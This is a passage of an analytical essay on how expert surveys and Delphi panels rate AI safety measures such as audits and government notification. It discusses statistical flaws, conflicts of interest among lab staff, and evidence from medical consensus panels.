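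With so few people, a test like this can easily miss a real difference. For example, 22 lab staff and 22 others rated notification of a government. Given how much their answers varied, the true gap would have to be nearly 0.9 points for a simple comparison of the two means to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it, even before any correction for multiple tests. The observed gap was 0.68 points, so the lack of a significant result is only weak evidence that the two groups agreed.

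Chance could explain the largest gaps between lab staff and everyone else. A rough test is whether a gap is more than twice its standard error. Only three of the 50 gaps are that large: notifying a government, pausing, and scrutiny between labs. If the two groups had identical views, we would still expect two or three gaps of that size by chance. Some of the three may well be real, but we can't tell which from the survey.

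Scrutiny between labs has the largest gap between the mean ratings of lab staff and others, but it also has some of the fewest ratings, from 18 lab staff and 12 others. If two of those 12 had answered "strongly agree" instead of "somewhat disagree", their group's mean would have been 0.75 and the gap would have halved.

The claim that lab staff agreed more overall is based on a different test, the Mann-Whitney U test. This test pairs every rating from one group with every rating from the other, and U is the number of pairs in which the first group's rating is higher, with ties counting as half. If the groups do not differ, U should be about half the number of pairs. Schuett and colleagues report a U of 325,295 for labs against academia and 1,106,715 for labs against civil society, and describe both differences as highly significant (p < 0.001).

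These numbers are far too large for a comparison of people. If each respondent contributed a single average, 25 lab staff and 13 academics would make only 25 × 13 = 325 pairs. Schuett and colleagues must therefore have entered every rating separately, although each person gave dozens of them. The test assumes that the ratings are independent, but they aren't, because someone who readily chooses "strongly agree" will tend to do so on every practice. The test counts that tendency as up to 50 separate pieces of evidence, which makes the result look much more certain than it is. Before collecting the data, Schuett and colleagues had planned a regression analysis to test for the effect of sector, but they dropped it because the sample was too small.

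There is a more basic problem with the figure for civil society, which is that it is impossible. U cannot exceed the number of pairs. Even if all 25 lab staff and all 13 people from civil society had rated all 50 practices, the number of pairs would be

(25 × 50) × (13 × 50) = 812,500,

and the published U is more than a third higher than that. Using a larger comparison group doesn't rescue it. According to the appendix, lab staff gave 1,119 usable ratings and all the other respondents in the comparison gave 895, which makes 1,001,505 pairs, still fewer than the published figure.

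The breakdown of the sample does not resolve this either, since it confirms the group sizes of 25, 13 and 13. The mistake could be one miscopied number, or it could be in the analysis itself, in which case the p-value might be wrong too. Schuett and colleagues posted their code and the survey answers on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, but withheld everything about respondents' sectors to protect their anonymity. Promising anonymity was reasonable in such a small field, but without the sector data nobody outside the team can rerun the comparison.

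The U for academia is at least possible, but it supports a gap of 0.38 points between labs and academia that does not appear in the appendix, where academics were slightly more favourable. The finding that lab staff were more favourable overall should therefore be set aside until the team can check it. Schuett and colleagues were also cautious about it, and warned that tests on samples this small can be "capricious".

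The survey is good evidence that support for audits, risk assessments and dangerous-capability evaluations did not depend on lab staff, but it included too few people to show whether they lowered the ratings for government notification or the pause rule. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gap between lab staff and others on a question like notification, a survey would need answers from about 65 people in each group, which is more people in total than GovAI invited. It would also have to ask people for their reasons, which this survey did not, because a lab employee who rates government notification low could be protecting the company or could know something about how such notices work in practice.

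## Does a stake in the outcome change how experts rate?

A safety researcher at an AGI lab may give government notification a low rating for several reasons, only some of which are bias.

The most obvious stake is financial. Many lab employees own shares in their company or will receive some if they stay, so they can lose money if a rule delays a release. The sums may soon be easier to see, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning in September to offer shares to the public within a year, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026). Loyalty can also lower a rating, since a researcher who admires the company may take a notification duty as an accusation.

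Both are motivational biases, and Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, point out that such biases are not always conscious. A respondent can therefore be sincere and still biased. For instance, people often underestimate how long a software project will take, even when nobody is pressing them for a short estimate.

Confidentiality duties affect what people can say more than what they believe. A researcher may know that an earlier notice to a government leaked but be unable to mention it, and so have to give a rating without the fact that would justify it. Other staff may ignore the survey because they worry about saying too much.

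Some differences between lab staff and others probably existed before the staff were hired, because people who think no company should build AGI rarely apply to one that is building it. Lab staff would therefore differ from academics even if being paid by a lab had changed nobody's mind. Differences that arise this way reflect neither bias caused by the job nor greater expertise.

Familiarity with a measure brings both expertise and bias. Someone who has spent months red teaming models knows what kinds of fault red teaming uncovers, but may also approve of it simply because it is part of the routine. Private knowledge is more clearly a form of expertise. Lab staff can see how long a test delayed a launch and whether managers acted on the results, and outsiders mostly can't.

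A comparison of average ratings can't separate these influences, because it gives only their sum:

gap between groups = effect of stake + effect of selection + effect of knowledge.

The 0.68-point gap on government notification in the GovAI survey could come entirely from the first term or entirely from the last. The lack of a gap doesn't show that a stake made no difference, either. Lab staff and everyone else gave third-party audits almost the same rating. That could mean that employment had no effect, or that fear of delays lowered the lab staff's ratings by 0.4 points while good experiences with auditors raised them by 0.4.

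### Doctors who rate their own procedures

Health researchers have faced this problem for decades, because panels of doctors often rate treatments that some of them perform for a living. In a method developed at RAND, an American research organisation, a panel of usually nine people receives a long list of "indications", which describe the kinds of patients who might be given a treatment. Each member rates from 1 to 9 how appropriate the treatment would be for each kind of patient, first alone and then again after the panel has met.

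*Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter, Adams and Shekelle, 1995) compared two panels that rated the appropriateness of spinal manipulation for low back pain. One had both medical doctors and chiropractors (practitioners who specialise in manipulating the spine), and the other had only chiropractors. Both panels were more likely to call an indication inappropriate than appropriate, but the chiropractor-only panel called more indications appropriate than the mixed panel did.

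A difference like this can have large consequences when people apply the ratings. In a pilot study, Shekelle and colleagues (1995), in *The Appropriateness of Chiropractic Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back-Pain*, took patient records from eight practising chiropractors and judged the same care by each panel's criteria. They found 38 per cent of the care appropriate by the mixed panel's criteria, compared with 74 per cent by the chiropractors' criteria. The two sets of criteria gave the same result in only 48 per cent of cases. An insurer that covered only appropriate care would have paid for about twice as much treatment under the chiropractors' criteria as under the mixed panel's.

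Surgeons show a similar pattern. In *Effect of panel composition on physician ratings of appropriateness*, Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997) compared the ratings of three vascular surgeons with those of the other six doctors on a RAND panel on surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysms (dangerous swellings of the body's main artery). Across 782 indications, the surgeons' average rating for appropriateness was 5.1 and the others' was 4.5. The gap was wider for ratings of whether surgery was necessary, at 6.8 against 5.8 across 221 indications. The surgeons' ratings also agreed more closely with guidelines issued by their own professional societies.

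The average for the whole panel was

(3 × 5.1 + 6 × 4.5) ÷ 9 = 4.7,

so leaving out the surgeons would have lowered it by only 0.2. The average hides the disagreement, as it did with government notification in the GovAI survey. The long list of indications also makes the result look firmer than it is, because all 782 of the surgeons' averages come from the same three people, and one keen surgeon could account for much of the gap.

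*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) reports the same tendency across a much larger body of research. The review covers 22 comparisons of individuals within panels and 30 comparisons between groups. Practitioners who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than those who don't. Hutchings and Raine found little general evidence about which participant characteristics matter other than specialty, and no clear pattern by country.

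They also report that people whose own work is subject to performance criteria are more critical of those criteria than others are, which may be closer to the situation of lab staff. A red teamer who rates red teaming is like a surgeon who rates surgery, but a lab employee who rates a duty to notify the government is more like a doctor who rates the targets that managers will use to judge doctors. If this analogy holds, lab staff should rate their own safety work generously and checks that others impose on them more harshly. The GovAI ratings only partly fit this pattern, since lab staff supported audits and incident reporting as much as everyone else did.

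These studies compare one group's ratings with another's rather than with patient outcomes, so they don't show whether the practitioners were wrong. Surgeons may overrate surgery because they earn their living from it and trained for years to do it. They may also rate it highly because they have seen patients recover whom a family doctor would have thought beyond help.

### Financial ties and medical recommendations

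Surgeons earn income and gain experience from the same operations, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Drug company payments are somewhat easier to separate from experience, because a doctor can know a drug well without taking the manufacturer's money. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, reviewed 21 studies that compared documents written by people with and without conflicts of interest. They calculated a relative risk, the proportion of conflicted documents that recommend a drug or device divided by the proportion of unconflicted documents that do.

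| Type of document | Documents | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

If 50 of every 100 unconflicted documents recommended a drug, a relative risk of 1.26 would mean that 63 of every 100 conflicted ones did. The confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, would run from about 55 to 72. For each type of document alone, the interval includes a relative risk of 1, which would mean no association. Only the combined analysis excludes 1, and Nejstgaard and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance.

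In 15 of the 21 studies, the documents might also have differed in ways unrelated to money, such as covering different drugs for different patients. Companies also have good reason to hire consultants who already like their drugs, in which case the enthusiasm led to the payment. Nejstgaard and colleagues conclude that financial conflicts are associated with favourable recommendations, not that they cause them. Even so, Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines*, a version of the same review, suggests that doctors and patients rely mainly on documents whose authors have no financial conflicts.

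The evidence on conflicts that don't involve money is even more limited. A single study of 12 guidelines found that those with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening (relative risk 2.10), but the interval runs from 0.92 to 4.77. Nejstgaard and colleagues say it is uncertain whether such conflicts affect recommendations.

An effect of this size would matter little for a safety measure that nearly everyone supports, but it could easily decide whether a contested one gets a majority. We can only guess whether the effect would be the same size at AGI labs. A salary and shares are a stronger tie than an occasional consulting fee, and they may bias experts against a costly measure rather than in favour of a product. The psychological literature doesn't help much here either. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list experimental and field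 evidence for wishful thinking about costs, deadlines and future events. They found only anecdotes for the bias closest to the worry about lab staff, in which experts shade their estimates to favour the option they want.

### What lab staff say in public and in private

Few studies directly compare AI experts who have a stake in the outcome with those who don't, and they mostly cover attitudes to companies rather than particular safety measures. In Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, published in 2025, AI experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly. eWeek reported that 55 per cent of all the experts had little or no confidence in American companies, compared with 59 per cent of the public. Industry experts may trust the companies more because the companies pay them,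 because they have seen the safeguards from the inside, or because people who distrust AI companies tend to work elsewhere.

Other evidence suggests that some employees are more worried than they appear in public. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about the technology, one colleague wrote in a staff group chat that they had all been saying the same thing and it was "just public-facing now". The Irish Times also reported, citing six employees at leading AI companies, that some staff were urging executives to pause development. In these cases the job seems to have affected what people said in public more than what they thought. An anonymous survey would pick up such views, but it would not correct a bias that respondents don't know they have.

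In a survey described in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned the fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent the fear of losing equity. This is weak evidence, because the survey came from a marketing agency and "AI workers" covers many people who have never worked at an AGI lab. Still, the reasons are plausible, and one would expect concerns about equity and reputation to distort a rating that an employer might see.

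What lab staff do say openly is also hard to explain by self-interest alone. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary. People who cared only about the value of their shares would hardly ask for that. But signing did not always mean defying the boss, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too, according to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*. And only people who agreed with the letter signed it, so we can't infer from it what a typical employee thinks.

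The letter also asked for an international effort, which would presumably bind competitors. A lab that pauses along with everyone else may lose very little. In September, The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* described Amodei's proposal to embed an independent evaluator in every frontier AI company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the proposal. Both men may simply think it would make AI safer, but a large company can also absorb the cost of an evaluator more easily than a small rival can. A stake in the outcome may therefore raise a rating as well as lower it, and the direction can depend on whether the question refers to "your lab" or "all labs".

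### The missing industry respondents

Uuk and colleagues had the opposite problem from the GovAI survey, with very few answers from industry. They approached about 52 people in industry and 6 responded (12 per cent), compared with 27 per cent of academics and 29 per cent of non-profit staff.

Uuk and colleagues say that this could have tilted the answers towards "more theoretical or cautionary viewpoints", and that the survey may have missed practical knowledge about whether the measures can work. They offer these explanations tentatively because the sample was small. Company rules about outside surveys might explain some of the low response. The survey's links to the Future of Life Institute might also have contributed. Three of its six authors worked there, and the non-profit was behind a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

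It is possible to estimate how much the missing people could have mattered. Suppose that agreement with some measure was 50 percentage points lower in industry than elsewhere, which would be an enormous gap. Restoring industry from 7.9 per cent of the sample to 17.2 per cent, its share of the people approached, would then lower overall agreement by

(17.2% − 7.9%) × 50 = 4.65 percentage points.

That would not overturn the support for audits or incident reporting, though it could push a measure with 51 per cent support below half. If industry had made up 49 per cent of the sample, as lab staff did in the GovAI survey, the same gap would have lowered agreement by about 21 points. So the shortage of industry respondents is a minor flaw for estimating how the field as a whole would vote, but a more serious one for judging whether a measure can work inside a company, because six people have most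 of the sample's practical experience.

The people who did answer also had a stake in the outcome. An academic may have built a career on a method, and a non-profit may depend on donors who worry about catastrophes. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, a critique of how medical guidelines are developed, points out that academics on panels can gain research funding and professional standing when guidelines cite their work. It also warns that researchers who have staked their careers on a theory tend to resist the idea that it has no merit.

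Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also count excessive caution as a motivational bias. Experts sometimes make deliberately conservative estimates when the outcome could be harmful, as often happens in environmental risk analysis. This caution could raise or lower ratings of safety measures. Someone who exaggerates the danger from AI may endorse every measure on the list, but may also conclude that nothing as mild as an audit could be effective. A cautious panel would therefore probably inflate ratings of whether labs should adopt a measure more reliably than ratings of whether it would work.

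### Separating bias from knowledge

A survey can ask people to explain their ratings. If lab staff oppose notifying a government because "it would slow us down", that is a burden on the company, and a legislator can decide how much it should count. If they say officials have no secure way to store the documents, someone can check. Uuk and colleagues collected about 120 pages of written comments, which make their results easier to interpret than a table of averages alone would be.

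People are good at finding respectable arguments for what they already want to believe, so an expert's reasons don't prove good faith. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend challenging experts with counterfactuals and probing for evidence that supports the other side. A lab employee who can't name any advantage of notification, or an activist who can't name a drawback, probably hasn't thought about it very hard. This test is less useful on the topics lab staff know best, because confidentiality limits what they can say.

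Comparing current with former lab staff better isolates the effect of holding the job, because people who leave give up the salary but keep what they learned and whatever outlook led them to join. If former staff rated notification much as academics do, that would suggest the stake affects current staff's ratings, but if they rated it as current staff do, knowledge or outlook would better explain why staff and academics differ.

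But people don't leave at random. The Straits Times places Coxon alongside Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind in August and now sees a "terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years. Both are former insiders, but researchers who leave in alarm don't represent those who leave for other reasons, such as a partner's new job in another city. A better study would question the same people before and after they left, and record why they left and whether they still held shares. It would have to be quick, because knowledge of a lab's internal systems goes out of date within months.

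Researchers could also measure knowledge separately from employment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, records whether each person is a safety researcher, an academic or an industry professional, and how familiar they are with safety research. If a survey about safety measures collected similar data, researchers could compare the ratings of lab staff with those of outsiders who know about as much. Any difference would be harder to attribute to one group knowing less, though outsiders who know the published research may still not have seen a lab's unpublished test results.

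Predictions allow a sharper test, because reality eventually marks them. Suppose a lab researcher privately thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that auditors will find a serious fault in the next model, but is tempted to say 10 per cent because it sounds better for the company. A scoring rule penalises a forecast according to how far it was from the result. One common rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. By the researcher's own lights, the expected penalty for answering honestly is

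0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21,

and the expected penalty for saying 10 per cent is

0.3 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.25.

Honesty gives the better expected score. Nobody with valuable shares will change their answer for 0.04 points, but the scores can also help detect knowledge and bias. It would be evidence of knowledge if lab staff's forecasts were more accurate than outsiders', and of bias if their errors consistently suited their employers. Lab staff could easily show both, as could auditors or academics on questions that affect them.

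Hypothetical bets can expose a biased estimate before the outcome is known. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe asking an expert for a median, the value that the true figure is equally likely to fall above or below. The expert is then offered a choice between two bets with the same prize, one that the true figure is above the median and one that it is below. The expert should have no preference, but most strongly prefer one bet and are then easily persuaded to change their estimate.

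Bets and scores apply only to the factual beliefs behind a rating, such as how often notices leak or how long audits take. Lab staff might forecast these well and still oppose telling a government about their models, because they care more than a legislator does about keeping the state out of research. Better forecasting won't resolve that disagreement, because it is about values.

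## How does a Delphi study work, and what have Delphi panels said about AI measures?

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions, read each other's reasons without names attached, and then answer again. A lab employee who knows why notices to governments tend to leak might change the others' minds by explaining it, whereas in a one-off survey they would never see the explanation. Because the answers are anonymous, experts can change their minds without embarrassment.

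The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, the organisation behind the panels of doctors who rated surgery and spinal manipulation. RAND traces it to the late 1940s. In an early application, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount, a question on which nobody had data.

### How the rounds work

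*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) defines a Delphi by four features. The experts answer anonymously, they answer more than once, they see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, and the organisers take the average of the final answers as the group's judgement, so the experts don't have to negotiate a joint statement.

The organisers first recruit a panel. Rowe and Wright recommend five to 20 people whose knowledge covers different parts of the problem. Experiments with groups of three to 11 people found no clear effect of group size on accuracy, but knowledge of the subject seems to matter. In one experiment, computing staff and naval personnel estimated quantities the researchers could look up. Their accuracy improved over the rounds on questions from their own field and got worse on other questions. So it may be unwise to have people keep revising ratings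 outside their field.

In the classic version, experts say which issues matter in an open-ended first round, and a facilitator turns their replies into a questionnaire for the later rounds. Most organisers now start with a fixed list instead, which saves time but can leave out important issues. An open first round could have filled some of the gaps in the GovAI survey's list.

After each round of ratings, the facilitator sends everyone the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. Experts whose answers fall outside that range may have to explain them. Rowe and Wright prefer to collect anonymous reasons from every expert, because two people can give the same rating for different reasons. One expert might rate audits as moderately useful because auditors are competent but slow, and another because auditors are quick but easily fooled.

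The rounds stop when the answers stop changing much, even if the experts still disagree. If half the panel has settled on 2 and the other half on 5, more rounds would only pressure people who have good reasons to differ. Three rounds are usually enough. In one experiment accuracy improved until the third round and then declined, and in another it improved until the fourth. Some panellists also drop out with each extra round, and they may be the least able or just the busiest.

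Many organisers also set a threshold for consensus, but there is no standard one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) required at least 90 per cent of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent to be exactly on it.

### Learning or conformity?

Suppose ten experts rate the statement "A yearly outside audit would uncover most serious safety failures at an AGI lab" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

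| Round | Ratings | Mean | Within one point of the median | Exactly on the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 3.5 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3.8 | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 3.9 | 100% | 70% |

The median is 4 throughout, and by Saeri and colleagues' rule the panel reaches consensus in the third round.

The experts may have learned from each other. Perhaps the one who started at 1 thought that auditors never see a company's internal test results, and moved up to 3 after another panellist explained that recent contracts give them access. Two of those who started at 5 may have come down to 4 after reading that an audit takes months while the models change every few weeks. In that case, the final ratings draw on more facts than any one panellist had at the start.

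But the same table could come from a panel that learned nothing. The experts see that the median is 4 and move their ratings towards it. The one who started at 1 is a former auditor who knows from experience that companies hide their worst results, but she gets tired of being the outlier and raises her rating to 3. The result then barely reflects her knowledge, which was the best the panel had. Anonymity prevents a domineering colleague from pressuring her, but she still feels pressure to move towards the median.

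Drop-outs can also produce convergence. If the two lowest raters leave after the first round and nobody else changes their answer, the mean rises from 3.5 to 4.0 and the share of ratings within one point of the median goes from 70 to 88 per cent. Organisers can check for this by reporting the first-round answers of the people who left. To distinguish learning from conformity, they should ask anyone who changes a rating which argument persuaded them.

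### Does it make the answers more accurate?

Experiments suggest that Delphi groups do better than averaged individual estimates or ordinary group discussion. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviews studies that compared Delphi with averaging the estimates of people who never interact. Delphi was more accurate in 12 of them, less accurate in two and tied in two. It also did better than ordinary group discussion in five studies and worse in one. It had no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

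Some of that advantage may come simply from Delphi panellists having longer to think before they answer again, regardless of what the other experts said. Several researchers tested this with control groups who re-estimated without feedback, and found that feedback made no useful difference or made the estimates worse. However, the feedback in such experiments was usually just a mean or a median.

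Rowe and Wright (1996) compared three ways of having people repeat their estimates: with no feedback, with the group's averages, and with other people's reasons but no averages. Accuracy improved most in the group that saw reasons. Its members changed their forecasts less readily than the others, but when they did, they tended to move closer to the truth. People who saw only averages changed their forecasts more but didn't tend to become more accurate. So a Delphi that feeds back only a median is likely to bring panelists closer together without making them more accurate.

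These experiments differed greatly from an expert panel on AI safety. Many of the participants were students, and many of the questions were about almanac facts, such as the diameter of Jupiter. The researchers could look up the right answer, which nobody can do for the effect of an audit law. Counting wins and losses also gives a small, careless study the same weight as a large, careful one. The experiments are a reason to prefer Delphi to a committee meeting, but they don't show how much to trust a panel's views on AI.

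Critics of the method object that consensus is not the same as effectiveness. A threshold measures how close the answers are to each other, and a panel can agree perfectly on something false. This is likeliest when the experts share an assumption. Suppose that each of ten experts estimates how much an audit law would reduce serious incidents, and that their errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the error of the average is typically about

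20 ÷ √10 ≈ 6 points.

But if half of the variance comes from a mistake they all make, such as overestimating how much auditors can see, it is

20 × √(0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 15 points.

Increasing the panel to 272 people would reduce this only to about 14 points. Further rounds might remove the individual mistakes but not the shared one, unless somebody on the panel notices it. If nobody does, the panel would look more certain but still be wrong. Recruiting people with different backgrounds therefore helps more than recruiting many people with the same one.

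### 272 experts and an unnamed package

Saeri and colleagues, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 (79 per cent) completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Between rounds, they saw charts of the panel's ratings and the written reasons behind them.

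For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are, without adding any measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

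Under business as usual, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, five risks were still above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. None of the 24 fell below 5 per cent. The size of the reduction varied between risks, as the average estimates for four of them show.

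| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics, a race in which developers release unsafe systems, falls by more than half, and the centralisation of power falls by about two-fifths. The panel apparently thought practical steps could do more to limit racing than to limit the centralisation of power.

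These figures are closer to an estimate of what each expert's favourite measures would achieve than of what safety measures in general achieve. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the second scenario short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor people on a number they couldn't interpret. They accept that different experts may therefore have imagined different sets of policies.

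Two experts might each lower their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from 20 to 12 per cent while assuming different packages of measures. One has audits and incident reporting in mind, while the other is thinking of limits on computing power and no audits. Their average reduction is eight percentage points, but we can't infer from it how much audits reduce the risk.

Even if everyone had imagined the same package, the study would give only its total effect. With two measures in the package,

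8 points = effect of audits + effect of incident reporting + effect of combining them.

Audits could account for all eight points or for none. A panel would have to rate the package with and without audits to find out. The word "cost-effective" in the scenario also encourages each expert to assume that the measures work, because an expert who considers audits useless would leave them out of a cost-effective package.

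Saeri and colleagues say that they did not ask which mitigations would work or how tractable each risk is, and they suggest a separate Delphi on those questions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, goes further and lists rules and systems to enforce them among the implications of the findings. The panel did hold AI developers and governance bodies mainly responsible for addressing the risks, but a person can think governments are responsible for addressing a problem without thinking that any particular law would help.

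The percentages also need some care. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but it could also mean a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. They also point out that their experts specialize in AI risk and may be more worried than other experts, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting. If the same tendency inflates the estimates for both scenarios, the difference between them may be more reliable than either figure, though it would still be the effect of an unknown package of measures.

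### A Delphi that looks for disagreement

The computer scientist Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi in 1970 for questions about what governments ought to do, which often have no correct answer for a panel to converge on. Its organisers try to bring out the full range of positions and the assumptions behind them, so a panel can succeed without reaching agreement. They typically ask how desirable a policy is separately from how likely or feasible it is.

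In mid-2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues used this approach to study European AI policy (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Of these, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Only 12 answered both, so 29 people took part in total. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

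The panel thought many desirable policies were unlikely. For example, 86 per cent considered robust instruments of global AI governance desirable by the end of the decade, but only 28 per cent considered them likely. Conversely, 81 per cent expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up, and nobody thought this desirable. Ojanen and colleagues call this mismatch a "desirability-probability gap".

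The gap doesn't show why a policy is unlikely to happen. The obstacle could be a shortage of skilled inspectors, which money might solve, or a veto, which it won't.

The study also didn't use repeated rounds in the usual way. The second questionnaire had new questions and only a general summary of the first round's findings, partly because so many newcomers had joined. Ojanen and colleagues defend this as a way to hear more perspectives, which is reasonable for a Policy Delphi. But nobody revised an earlier answer, so in that respect the study resembles two linked surveys and can't show whether anyone changed their mind because of other people's arguments.

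Their consensus labels can also be misleading. They combined neighbouring points on the five-point scale and called the agreement "high" if more than 80 per cent of answers fell into the combined group. For example, 41 per cent thought it unlikely that governments would severely restrict ever larger models for safety reasons and another 41 per cent were neutral, which counted as high consensus. But 58 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that the EU should regulate chips and computing power, which counted as no consensus. A reader who saw only the labels might think the panel had a firmer view on the first question.

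In the second round, 80 per cent of respondents disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. One respondent cited the UK, where developers had promised early access to their models for testing but, the respondent said, had not provided it. When asked what would keep the EU's AI Act effective as the technology changes, 84 per cent said it was important to give the authorities enough resources for enforcement, a higher share than for any other option.

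Few respondents came from industry, so the vote against self-regulation is not surprising. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's make-up may have increased its faith in regulation. But if five more people from industry had answered and all had favoured self-regulation, roughly two-thirds of the panel would still have opposed it.

### Why did mandatory audits do so badly in America?

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) found almost the opposite in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. In January and February 2025, they ran a three-round online Delphi for RAND with 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy. The panel assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures as incentives for AI developers to make a catastrophe less likely.

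The experts were not very optimistic about any of the measures, and thought it uncertain whether most were desirable or feasible. The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government-imposed restrictions on actors. The panel also thought it unlikely that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

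By the end of the study, the participants had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. They could well have learned this from each other, since one expert may know about obstacles in the Senate and another about the shortage of qualified auditors. Questions about feasibility are especially likely to make a panel more pessimistic, because one serious obstacle can block a proposal, while one advantage is rarely enough to make it feasible. But the participants could also have been influenced by a pessimistic group average or by the news. The first round took place in the month when Donald Trump, who opposes binding AI regulation, returned to the White House.

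The most striking result is that mandatory audits ranked low. Third-party audits ranked near the top in both the GovAI survey and the one by Uuk and colleagues, but the three groups of experts were judging different things.

| | Schuett and colleagues | Uuk and colleagues | Romanosky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Spring 2023 | August 2024 | January and February 2025 |
| Respondents | 51, about half of them lab staff | 76 from several fields, 8% from industry | 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy |
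| Measure | Audits that labs commission | Audits required by law | Mandatory audits |
| Question | Should labs do it? | Would it reduce the risk? | Is it desirable and feasible as an incentive? |
| Enforcement | Not specified | Respondents told to assume good execution and a competent regulator | Feasibility was part of the judgement |
| Rounds | One | One | Three |

One difference is that the GovAI statement was about labs commissioning audits, not governments requiring them. An expert can want every lab to hire auditors and still oppose a law requiring it, perhaps for fear that compulsory audits would become a formality. But compulsion can't be the whole explanation, because most of Uuk and colleagues' respondents still expected legally required audits to be effective.

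The assumption about enforcement probably matters more. An American expert judging feasibility in early 2025 couldn't assume there would be a regulator at all, let alone a competent one. Without contradiction, one person could strongly agree that labs should commission audits, agree that a well-run audit law would reduce risk, and rate mandatory audits as infeasible because they don't expect Congress to pass them.

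The order of RAND's list supports this explanation. The two categories at the top can go ahead without a new federal law, while all three at the bottom involve government compulsion. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how much the measures require of the government. That is useful to a foundation deciding what to support this year, but less useful to a legislator, who helps decide what is feasible. If legislators drop a proposal because experts predict it won't pass, the prediction comes true regardless of the proposal's merits.

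Feasibility can't be the whole explanation, because the panel also doubted how desirable most of the categories were. Desirability includes costs and side effects that Uuk and colleagues' question about effectiveness left out, such as the burden on smaller companies or the risk that a weak audit gives false reassurance. "Audit" is also a vague term that can mean a few weeks of testing on one model or permanent access to a whole company, and experts who had the first in mind could reasonably expect little from it.

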